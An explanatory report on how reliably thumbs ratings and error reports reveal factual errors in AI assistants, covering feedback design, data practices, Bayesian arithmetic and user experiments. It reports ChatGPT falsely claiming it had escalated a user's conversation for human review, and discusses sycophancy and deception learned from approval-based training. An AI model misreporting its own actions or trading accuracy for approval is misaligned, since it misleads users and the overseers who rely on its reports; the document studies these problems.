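# The reliability of user ratings and error reports for correcting factual errors in AI systems

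## How users give feedback and where it goes

User feedback is the information people give a developer, deliberately or through their behaviour, about the answers they get from AI assistants such as ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google). These assistants run on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of writing and sometimes produce false statements. A factual error is a statement in an answer that is false, or that the cited source does not support, whether or not the user notices. According to OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, typical errors are wrong dates and definitions, invented quotations and references to nonexistent studies, sometimes stated in a confident tone.

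All three companies ask users to help catch these errors. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* advises people who spot a false statement to click thumbs-down and explain. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* gives similar advice, but it offers the button for responses that were "unhelpful", which is importantly different from "false". User feedback is plentiful, cheap to collect, and drawn from real use, but people click for many reasons, and often they asked the question because they did not know the answer.

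### The forms of feedback

The most familiar form is the thumbs rating, a one-click vote, up or down, on a single answer. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 of them collected feedback. The usual design starts with a two-way vote and often goes on to a menu of preset reasons, a text box, or both. Nearly all of the products asked for negative feedback; fewer asked for positive feedback, or they asked for less detail about it. (The sample leaned towards free, English-language products from large companies, so smaller products may well do worse.)

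Users can turn a vote into an error report, meaning feedback that an answer is factually wrong, through the menu and the text box. A thumbs-down alone doesn't identify the problem as a factual error. Even the menu choice is less reliable evidence than it looks. The menus in the study always had options for output quality, such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but some of the 24 eBay employees who reviewed a selection of the forms found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Frik and colleagues, who worked with eBay, also watched 13 of its customers try a prototype. The customers disagreed about whether the thumbs under a single generated item rated that item or the whole feature. Some who had a serious problem to report passed over the thumbs at first because they thought the thumbs were for voting, and looked for a proper way to report it.

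*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's interface collected feedback in 2023. Clicking either thumb opened a text window with checkboxes based on the idea that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. When users regenerated an answer, the interface also had them rate the new one as better, worse or the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 users and concluded that these features encourage quick, frequent, individual comments on performance and discourage discussion among users. As a result, one user has no easy way to see, check or dispute another user's report of a factual error.

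In a side-by-side choice, the developer shows two answers to the same prompt and the user picks one. Google calls this "preference voting" in AI Studio, its tool for developers, and uses it to learn which outputs people find most helpful. The choice ranks the two answers but doesn't show whether either is correct. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Stupid Feature*, a ChatGPT user complained of having to choose between two totally wrong answers. Either choice would have led OpenAI to record a wrong answer as the preferred one. Another forum user, in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, reported deleting the chat whenever asked to choose.

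Many people never use the feedback buttons and instead tell the assistant that it was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied these corrections and other user reactions in two public collections of chat logs. Following earlier work, they sorted negative feedback into four kinds: the user rephrases the request, points out an error without correcting it, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for something that was missing. In roughly a hundred conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

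That is a lot of feedback, but relatively little of it may concern facts. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for a label on the y-axis of a plot. Developers also have to find the feedback messages before they can use them. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for this task, it found 36% of the feedback messages in the fully labelled conversations, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Current models probably do better.

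Even a correctly identified complaint may reflect only one person's wishes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. They used a model to judge whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to every future user with the same question, and 47.9% was judged to apply. A human annotator checked 165 of these judgments and agreed with 86.1%, so about half seems a fair estimate.

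The last form is behaviour that the user doesn't intend as feedback. The standard example is regenerating an answer. According to a reply in the forum thread *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a "Try again" button has replaced ChatGPT's older "Regenerate" button, and the new answer overwrites the old one. Someone might press it because a date was wrong, because the answer was dull, or out of curiosity, and the click doesn't show which.

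### What the companies collect

In all three products, rating a response also sends the company the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a thumbs rating lets the company train its models on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* repeats this rule and adds that OpenAI may also use conversations with its support staff if the user has left training on.

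For Claude's consumer plans, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes much the same arrangement. Anthropic stores the whole conversation related to the feedback for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using it. Anthropic says it uses these conversations to analyse how well its services work, conduct research, study user behaviour, and train models. On business plans, which have a separate page under the same title, Anthropic does not train on chats by default, except when a user submits a thumbs rating or bug report. The owner of a business account can switch off the rating buttons for the whole organisation.

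Gemini users see buttons marked "Good response" and "Bad response" and can add a reason, a comment and files, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. People with school accounts, and some with work accounts, can only click one of the buttons. Users report general problems and legal complaints separately. Google keeps the feedback and the attached conversation for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that sending feedback also shares the last 24 hours of chats if the user has switched off Keep Activity, the setting that saves chats and allows training on them.

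Google also gives the most detail about human review of feedback. It says that specially trained teams review feedback. It also describes a more general programme in which reviewers read a subset of chats, assess whether the answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google then uses to improve its models.

None of these pages commits the company to checking a disputed statement or telling the user the outcome of a report. The closest exception is that under some privacy laws, including the EU's, people can ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data about them in Gemini's answers, through a legal request rather than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Frik and colleagues also found that most of the products they examined gave no indication of what would happen to feedback after the user sent it.

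### Telling the chatbot is not filing a report

Some of the eBay customers in that study expected, or at least wanted, to report a serious problem to the chatbot itself. A case from 2025 shows that this can go badly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read more than a million words of chat logs from Allan Brooks, a user whom ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month in the delusion that the fate of the world was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) recounts that Brooks eventually recognised what had happened and told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation internally for review. When Brooks questioned this, it insisted that it had raised a flag manually, and a few hours later it described the conversation as a high-severity incident awaiting human review.

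All of this was false. ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the chat, and OpenAI confirmed this to Adler. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. The second was a generic message about hallucination (false statements that a model makes up), with advice to give incorrect responses a thumbs-down.

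Brooks was reporting psychological harm, which is more serious than a wrong date, but an assistant can also apologise for a factual error and promise to pass on the correction when it has no channel for doing so. The correction may still reach OpenAI in a log that the company later trains on or searches, but that doesn't mean a person has received it and will act on it.

### Four uses of one thumbs-down

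Suppose an assistant tells a user that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1942, when it opened in 1932. The user notices the error and clicks thumbs-down without adding a comment. A developer can do roughly four things with that click.

A company can count ratings to compare two versions of a product in an A/B test, which gives one group of users the current version and another group a new one. Users are assigned at random, so a difference in the results is probably due to the change. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before releasing a model, and the measures include thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). If a user gives a thumbs-down because an answer has the wrong year for a bridge, the approval rate falls slightly, but the people reading the results don't see which year was wrong.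 The comparison can still be reliable with many mistaken ratings if they affect both versions equally, but they don't when the new version is more charming and less accurate.

The developer can also train the model on this feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. People cannot score every practice answer, so developers often use a reward model, a second model that learns from past human judgements to predict how much people would approve of a new answer. In the standard method, those judgements come from raters who compare pairs of answers, but ordinary users' ratings can also contribute to the scoring. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help teach its models how to behave.

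On this route, the click records disapproval of the whole answer. It doesn't identify the year as the error or supply the right one. With enough votes, a reward model could learn that wrong dates lower approval, but only if users notice them often enough. If users respond more strongly to tone, the model will mostly learn tone. The best-known danger is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. People tend to like agreement, so a model trained on approval can learn to agree with users who are wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, because it was sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings.

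Reports that name the problem are more useful for training than votes without an explanation. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI used feedback from users about non-factual answers, along with additional labelled comparisons, when it trained reward models to make GPT-4 hallucinate less than its predecessor.

A third possibility is to keep the conversation as a test item. A person or a reliable grading procedure first has to establish that the bridge opened in 1932. The developer can then ask each later model the bridge question and check its answer. The user's click is used only to identify a question worth asking. A flagged set, a collection of conversations that users marked as containing factual errors, is used in this way, but it misses errors that no user notices.

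Finally, a person can investigate the click the way a software company investigates a bug report. An investigator could look up the date, see whether the model had copied it from an unreliable website, and do something about the website. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review web domains reported through its content-reporting form and apply filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on bad sources. A mistaken report does little damage here because someone checks it before anything changes. But checking takes time, and a thumbs-down with no explanation gives the investigator almost nothing to start from.

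### Consistency and validity

"Reliable" ratings can mean ratings that are consistent or ratings that are valid. Ratings are consistent if the same user, shown the same answer again a week later, would vote the same way. For factual errors, ratings are valid if false answers get more thumbs-down than true answers that are otherwise alike.

Ratings can be perfectly consistent and still have no validity. A user who firmly believes that a bridge opened in 1942 will vote down the correct answer every time. Inconsistency also limits validity, since votes that flip at random cannot measure anything well, but a developer with many users can average much of it away. Ten thousand independent votes fix an approval rate to within about one percentage point, but they don't correct an error that the voters share. If hardly anyone knows when the bridge opened, a confident wrong date will earn about the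 same approval as the correct one, whether ten people vote or ten thousand.

Validity is therefore the main question for anyone who wants to correct factual errors with user feedback. OpenAI wrote in its account of the withdrawn update that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That may well be right, but it doesn't tell us how often the problem was a factual error.

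## What one rating can reveal about accuracy

A thumbs-down works somewhat like a medical screening test. Users vote down only some of the wrong answers, and they also vote down some correct ones that are too long, too blunt or unwelcome. How much a developer should conclude from a single thumbs-down depends on how often users vote down wrong answers, how often they vote down correct ones, and how common errors are.

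### True and false alarms

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000,000 answers, and 50,000 of them (5%) contain a factual error. If users vote down 3% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones, 1,500 wrong answers and 9,500 right answers get a thumbs-down. Precision, the share of voted-down answers that are wrong, is 1,500 out of 11,000, or 13.6%. Recall, the share of wrong answers that are voted down, is 3%. Users are three times as likely to vote down a wrong answer as a right one, but about six in seven thumbs-down go to right answers because there are nineteen times as many right answers as wrong ones.

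Now suppose the assistant also has a button marked "factually wrong". The button takes more effort to use and has a narrower meaning, so assume users press it on 0.4% of wrong answers and 0.02% of right ones (these figures are also invented). The developer gets 200 correct reports and 190 mistaken ones. Precision rises to about 51%, and recall drops to 0.4%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results more quickly. In its odds form, it is:

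odds of an error after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

*The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) explains a medical test's likelihood ratio as how many times more likely a result is in people with the disease than in people without it. For the thumbs-down, the ratio is 3% divided by 1%, or 3. For the button, it is 0.4% divided by 0.02%, or 20. Before any report, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 19. A thumbs-down raises them to 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or 13.6%. The button raises them to 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%.

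| Invented signal | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | 1,500 of 50,000 | 9,500 of 950,000 | 3 | 13.6% | 3% |
| "Factually wrong" button | 200 of 50,000 | 190 of 950,000 | 20 | 51.3% | 0.4% |

The button is much better for someone who investigates reports one by one, since about half of the checks turn up an error. Someone who wants to collect as many errors as possible would get 1,500 from the thumbs-down and only 200 from the button, but would have to check 11,000 thumbs-down answers to find them. With either signal, at least 97% of the errors go unreported.

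Precision also depends on the error rate, so reports become less trustworthy as the assistant improves, even if users behave in exactly the same way. If only 1% of the invented assistant's answers are wrong, the prior odds fall to 1 to 99, and the precision of a thumbs-down drops to about 3% and that of the button to 17%. The same problem affects medical tests. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* describes a test for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, that catches 79% of cases and wrongly flags 20.5% of healthy people. Its likelihood ratio is nearly 4, a little better than that of the invented thumbs-down. In a population where 8.4% have the disorder, 188 of every 254 positive results are false.

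By the same arithmetic, a thumbs-down is more likely to indicate a real error on topics where the assistant is often wrong. If half of its answers on a topic are wrong, a thumbs-down with a likelihood ratio of 3 means a 75% chance of an error. But the ratio would probably be lower on such a topic, because users may be least able to spot errors where assistants make the most.

### What an error costs in approval

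The likelihood ratio depends heavily on the noticing rate *d*, the share of wrong answers that users recognise as wrong. Suppose for now that every user rates every answer, and assume that users rate an answer with an unnoticed error exactly as they would rate a correct one. Let *a* be the approval rate when the user notices no error, and *b* the approval rate when the user notices one.

Correct answers then get an approval rate of *a*. Among wrong answers, users notice a share *d*, which get *b*, and miss the rest, which get *a*:

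approval of wrong answers = (1 − *d*)*a* + *db* = *a* − *d*(*a* − *b*)

The error penalty is the approval rate for right answers minus the approval rate for wrong answers of the same tone. Subtracting the expression above from *a* gives *d*(*a* − *b*).

Take invented values of 85% for *a* and 20% for *b*, so that a noticed error costs 65 points of approval. If users notice 30% of errors, the error penalty is 19.5 points. If they notice 10%, it is 6.5 points. Now suppose that a friendlier tone adds 10 points. A plain, correct answer gets 85% approval. A friendly, wrong answer gets 75.5% at the higher noticing rate and 88.5% at the lower one, so in the second case the wrong answer wins. The break-even noticing rate is 10/65, or about 15%. Harsher voting wouldn't rescue accuracy here: even if every user who noticed an error voted the answer down, the penalty at a 10% noticing rate would only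 be 8.5 points. (Experiments have measured both noticing rates and the effects of tone, and the real values vary a lot.)

A small lead in approval can have a large effect on training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model. In its idealised form, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training pressure, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. When *β* is small, a kind of answer becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the alternatives.

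In the example, suppose the reward is the approval rate and the model starts out giving the friendly wrong answer half the time and the plain right answer the other half. With *β* set to 50, a 3.5-point lead in approval raises the wrong answer's share from 50% to about 85%. At the higher noticing rate, the wrong answer trails by 9.5 points, and the same training cuts its share to under 1%. So training can strongly favor the right answer if enough users notice the errors. Shapira and colleagues add that training has little to amplify if the model almost never gives the bad answer to begin with, and that under strong optimization pressure, a few answers with extremely high rewards can matter more than the average.

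The economists Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation (2026)* applies their result to reward models. Users can judge tone at a glance, but they often have to look something up to judge accuracy.

Accuracy matters even less in an overall approval rate, because the error penalty applies only to wrong answers. If 5% of answers are wrong and users notice 30% of the errors, errors lower the invented assistant's overall approval by 5% of 19.5 points, or just under one point. A friendlier tone in every answer would raise approval by ten points, about ten times as much as eliminating every error. An A/B test could still detect the gain of about half a point from halving the errors, though doing so reliably with a conventional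 test would take roughly 90,000 ratings of each version. But a very slight change in tone could produce the same gain.

Halving the rate at which users notice errors would raise approval exactly as much as halving the number of errors. Training can therefore raise approval without improving accuracy, by making errors harder to see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formally models human raters who see only part of what an AI system did, and proves that training on their judgements can reward deception.

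### When the simple formula fails

The assumption about unnoticed errors probably makes ratings look more informative than they are. Users also mistake correct answers for errors. If they do so at a rate *f*, correct answers lose approval too, and the error penalty shrinks to (*d* − *f*)(*a* − *b*). With a noticing rate of 10% and a hypothetical *f* of 5%, the penalty is only 3.25 points. If more people reject the truth than the falsehood, as with a popular misconception, the penalty is negative and wrong answers get higher approval. Some unnoticed errors may also please users more than a correct answer would. For example, an invented citation looks more helpful than an admission that no such study exists.

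Users are also unlikely to notice all errors at the same rate, because people have more reason to check an answer that surprises them. Suppose that users notice 40% of the errors that contradict what they already believed and 5% of the errors that agree with it (both figures are invented). The penalties are then 26 points and 3.25 points, so a model can avoid most of the penalty for being wrong by making errors that agree with what the user already believes.

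*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) mathematically models a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable in a user's field as it advertises, when the user doesn't know how reliable the assistant is there. A more reliable assistant relies less on what the user already believed, so its best estimates tend to be further from that belief. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by having a weaker assistant exaggerate its estimates to resemble those of a more reliable one. More frequent checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company instead does best by moving some answers towards the user's existing belief, where users check them less often.

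The result is sycophancy even without any reward for agreement, which suggests that removing thumbs ratings from training might not remove the problem. The model is quite simplified, though. Cheng and Reshidi assume that the company commits to a policy in advance and that a check always reveals the truth, and they take users' checking habits as given.

### Why silence carries little information

Most answers get no rating at all, and the lack of a thumbs-down is very weak evidence that an answer is correct. In the invented example, 989,000 answers get no thumbs-down, and 48,500 of those are wrong. Learning that nobody voted an answer down therefore lowers the chance of an error only from 5% to 4.9%. In terms of Bayes' rule, the lack of a thumbs-down has a likelihood ratio of 97% divided by 99%, or 0.98, which barely changes the odds. A negative result is stronger evidence in the blood-sugar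 test for diabetes that Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh use as an illustration. That test catches 60% of cases, so a negative result lowers the probability of diabetes from 10% to about 5%.

Silence can be informative when most people respond. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, analysed 51,062 rare-coin auctions on eBay. Buyers left feedback on 68% of them, and 99% of that feedback was positive. Their simpler model estimated that 82% of satisfied buyers posted feedback, but fewer than 2% of mildly dissatisfied buyers did. By Bayes' rule, these estimates imply that a silent buyer had about a 55% chance of having been dissatisfied, compared with 18.5% for buyers in general. Their most detailed model put the share of satisfied buyers at 79%, far below the 99% suggested by the posted ratings.

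This success doesn't transfer easily to AI assistants. Dellarocas and Wood proved that, without extra assumptions, posted feedback isn't enough to determine how satisfied people were. They therefore assumed that traders either report honestly or stay silent, and they relied on eBay buyers and sellers rating each other, which gives two views of the same transaction. The developer of an AI assistant gets a rating only from the user, who may honestly approve of a false answer.

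*Learning from positive and unlabeled data (2018)* explains that an absence of labels can mean either that there are few cases to label or that people rarely label them. Suppose a developer has confirmed 200 error reports from a million answers. Those reports alone are equally consistent with 50,000 errors, of which users report 0.4%, and with 2,000 errors, of which they report 10%.

Drug regulators face the same difficulty with voluntary reports of side effects. According to the FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, these reports cannot be used to estimate how common a side effect is, partly because publicity and a drug's time on the market affect whether people report it. Similarly, a jump in error reports about an AI assistant might result from a news story about hallucination rather than a decline in accuracy.

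Unintended feedback, such as copying an answer, has this problem too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user may be satisfied with an answer and still not copy it. People might often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy part of an open-ended chat, even one they enjoyed. A developer who treated every uncopied answer as a failure would therefore penalise some kinds of conversation for reasons unrelated to quality.

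### Ratings missing not at random

If the missing ratings were like the ones that people gave, a developer could ignore them and average the rest. Statisticians call ratings "missing completely at random" when the chance that a rating is missing doesn't depend on any of the ratings. A weaker condition, "missing at random", allows that chance to depend on the ratings the analyst can see, but not on the missing ones. Ratings are "missing not at random" when the chance does depend on the missing ratings, typically because whether people rate something depends on what they think of it. The average of the observed ratings is then biased, and collecting more ratings in the same way doesn't fix it.

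The classic evidence comes from recommender systems, which predict what a person will like from past ratings. Marlin and Zemel, in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, note that nearly all research in that field had assumed that ratings were missing at random. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, using Yahoo's online radio service LaunchCast, where listeners could rate songs from one to five stars. They asked listeners to rate ten songs picked at random and compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the same people had given in normal use. Four-star and five-star ratings were many times more common among the songs that listeners had chosen to rate. When asked, 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

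The researchers also estimated that a listener's rating had about a 1% chance of appearing in the normal data if they thought the song deserved one star, and a 22.5% chance if they thought it deserved five. If opinions of a set of songs were spread evenly from one star to five, the true average would be 3, but the estimated response rates would produce an observed average of about 4.4. Some of the difference in response rates probably arose because listeners could steer the service towards music they liked, and so heard fewer songs they hated. Users of AI assistants also choose what to ask, and people who find an assistant unreliable on some topic may stop asking about it.

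The direction of the bias varies. In *WildFeedback (2024)*, a dataset built from AI chats, users were more likely to give feedback when they were dissatisfied, which would make an assistant look worse than it is. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this using about 10,000 AI answers that GPT-4 had already scored. They hid the scores and generated votes from imaginary users who responded more often when an answer was bad. About 62% of the answers were good, but only 26% of the votes were positive when dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond. Across the settings they tried, the simple average was off by 2.5 to 43 percentage points.

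Morandi and Viswanathan also explain why no method of averaging can fix this using the votes alone. The developer knows the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but not the share of good answers, the response rate for good answers or the response rate for bad ones, which makes "two equations in three unknowns". For example, suppose 10,000 answers receive 450 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. This would result if 90% of the answers were good and users responded to 5% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The same votes would also result if only 50% were good and users responded to 9% of the good ones and 4% of the bad ones.

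Their solution was to add rough assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, which brought the estimates within 4 to 13 points of the truth. This is encouraging, but it somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the response rate they assumed for satisfied users, 7%, was also the average they had built into the simulation. More importantly, the simulated users never misjudged an answer. Real users do, which makes the ratings wrong as well as incomplete. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this combination in recommender systems.

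### Where the real values have to come from

These formulas need empirical estimates of the error rate, the noticing rate, the approval rates with and without a noticed error, and the chance that a user responds at all. Theory can show that a 10% noticing rate would let tone outweigh accuracy, but not whether the real rate is 10% or 60%.

A fairly small amount of independent checking would help a lot, as the radio study showed. Marlin and colleagues used just 400 listeners' ratings of randomly chosen songs to estimate the response rates, which cut their prediction error for other listeners by over 40%. When the model learned the response rates mainly from ordinary ratings instead, its predictions were much less accurate.

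For an AI assistant, the equivalent is an audited sample, a random set of answers that someone has checked for accuracy without relying on user feedback. In the invented example, checking 1,000 random answers would find about 50 errors, and checking 500 answers with a thumbs-down would find about 68. Those two results and the total number of thumbs-down are enough to estimate precision, recall and the likelihood ratio. Sampling the thumbs-down separately helps because even 10,000 random answers would include only about 15 errors that users had voted down.

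The noticing rate is harder to measure, because a user who notices an error but leaves without giving feedback produces the same record as one who believed the answer. Measuring it requires giving people answers that contain known errors and finding out which errors they notice.

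## Experiments on whether people notice factual errors

In the largest recent experiment on whether people notice factual errors, participants rated incorrect chatbot answers almost as accurate as correct ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly a screenshot of a chatbot answering a single question. Each person was randomly assigned to see either a correct or an incorrect answer. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), the correct answers averaged 3.78 and the incorrect ones 3.63.

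The errors were not especially obscure. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight. Another misstated Newton's second law and multiplied instead of dividing, giving a block an acceleration of 8 instead of 2. The third gave a starting dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, that was five times too high. All participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before answering.

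Warren and colleagues report average ratings, not the share of people who missed the error. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the averages suggest that a random person who saw a correct answer would rate it higher than a random person who saw an incorrect one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust in the chatbot rose by about half a point on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong. In terms of the error penalty formula, an error lowers approval a lot when people notice it, but few people do.

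Participants rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others whether the answers were right or wrong, so the lower ratings reflected general caution and did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

People seem to think they are better at noticing errors than these experiments suggest. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, and 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy. Most said they checked answers some of the time, but only 14 said they always did.

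### Confidence labels and sources

Most participants also saw a "factuality indicator", a display meant to help them judge the answer. Some saw a label or speech bubble stating high or low confidence, some saw a percentage (85% or 30%), and some saw icons for sources, with or without a sentence about how far the sources agreed. High-confidence displays raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77. Participants rated correct answers higher than wrong ones by the same amount, so a wrong answer marked as high-confidence seemed about as accurate to them as a correct answer marked as low-confidence.

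The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct, so the displays couldn't have helped participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The experiment measured how much people follow such displays, and participants followed them about as much as they followed the content. Source icons on their own got the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79, but the differences between displays were too small to be statistically reliable. Participants saw only a static image and couldn't open the sources.

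Warren and colleagues had earlier interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, about similar designs. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't have to. The interviewees also wanted sources, though some admitted they might not open them. One had followed links to websites that didn't exist.

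Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a detectable effect on their trust or overall impression, probably because a confidence rating is only useful before people know the solution. However, trust fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence display. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because it breaks the expectation that the display created. Part of the larger fall may also be because trust started higher.

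Adding confidence labels or source icons could change the ratings people give right after reading, even if the answers stay the same. This matters for a developer who compares ratings from before and after such a change.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct. Given one right and one wrong answer, a participant had more confidence in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time. The models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out much of the information about reliability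 that the models' internal confidence contained.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and the uncertainty they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" reliably lowered their confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the ordinary explanations.

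But knowing that an answer is doubtful is different from knowing the right one. Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and better-matched wording didn't make those choices more accurate. They went along with the model in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A developer who treated these people's corrections as the truth would have made the model slightly worse. (The questions were hard and the participants mostly weren't experts, so corrections from people who know a subject could be much better.)

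### Subtle errors, blatant errors and the dislike button

An older experiment is unusually relevant to thumbs ratings because it recorded likes and dislikes as well as judgements of accuracy. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer each of 54 general-knowledge questions three times, once correctly, once with a subtle invention and once with a blatant one. When the question was what colour the sun looks from space, the correct answer was white, the subtle invention was pale violet, and the blatant one was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies were keeping this secret. Each of the 419 participants saw six answers of each kind.

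They recognised 29% of the subtle errors and 53% of the blatant ones. (Not everyone who missed an error believed it, since the five-point scale had a midpoint.) Their votes followed the severity of the error:

| Answer | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71% | 10% |
| Subtle error | 52% | 28% |
| Blatant error | 34% | 48% |

The error penalty in likes was therefore 19 points for a subtle error and 37 for a blatant one. A dislike was 2.7 times as likely on a subtle error as on a correct answer, and 4.6 times as likely on a blatant one. These likelihood ratios are close to the 3 used in the invented thumbs-down example, which is fairly encouraging for using votes to learn about accuracy.

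Votes outside the study are probably less informative. The participants voted on about 80% of the answers. They voted on each answer before rating its accuracy, but after the first one or two they would have realised that the study was about accuracy. Even so, they liked more than half of the answers with subtle errors.

Half of the participants also saw a warning that the answers might contain inaccurate information. The warning raised recognition of subtle errors from 25% to 32% and of blatant ones from 48% to 57%, without making people more suspicious of correct answers. Wrong answers received more dislikes with the warning but not reliably fewer likes, so a developer who counted only likes would have missed most of the benefit. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment with another aid, highlighting uncertain passages, which made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more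 of the right ones.

When people can't check the facts, they tend to judge by appearances. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations. An earlier study by Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with those on the forum Stack Overflow. It is often cited as evidence that people approve of flawed answers when the answers are wordy.

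### Medical advice, for laypeople and physicians

Laypeople did considerably better in a small study of medical chatbots. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 short exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Five of the exchanges contained wrong advice. On average, 58% of responses rejected this advice, 23% accepted it as accurate and the rest were neutral. Acceptance ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for a headache with disturbed vision, a more worrying symptom. Participants also rejected correct advice 14% of the time.

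The 58% figure may be too high. Everyone saw three exchanges about each problem, and the wrong one always came second, so people could compare it with correct advice on the same symptoms. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which advice was wrong without having a clinician review it. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Participants who felt more confident about health information didn't trust the advice detectably more or less than others did.

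In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), laypeople compared AI answers with doctors' answers. They gave low-accuracy AI answers an average trust rating of 4.06 and doctors' answers 3.85, a difference that could be due to chance. High-accuracy AI answers got 4.26. Accuracy may have had some effect on trust, but a rating of around 4 was little indication that an answer was poor.

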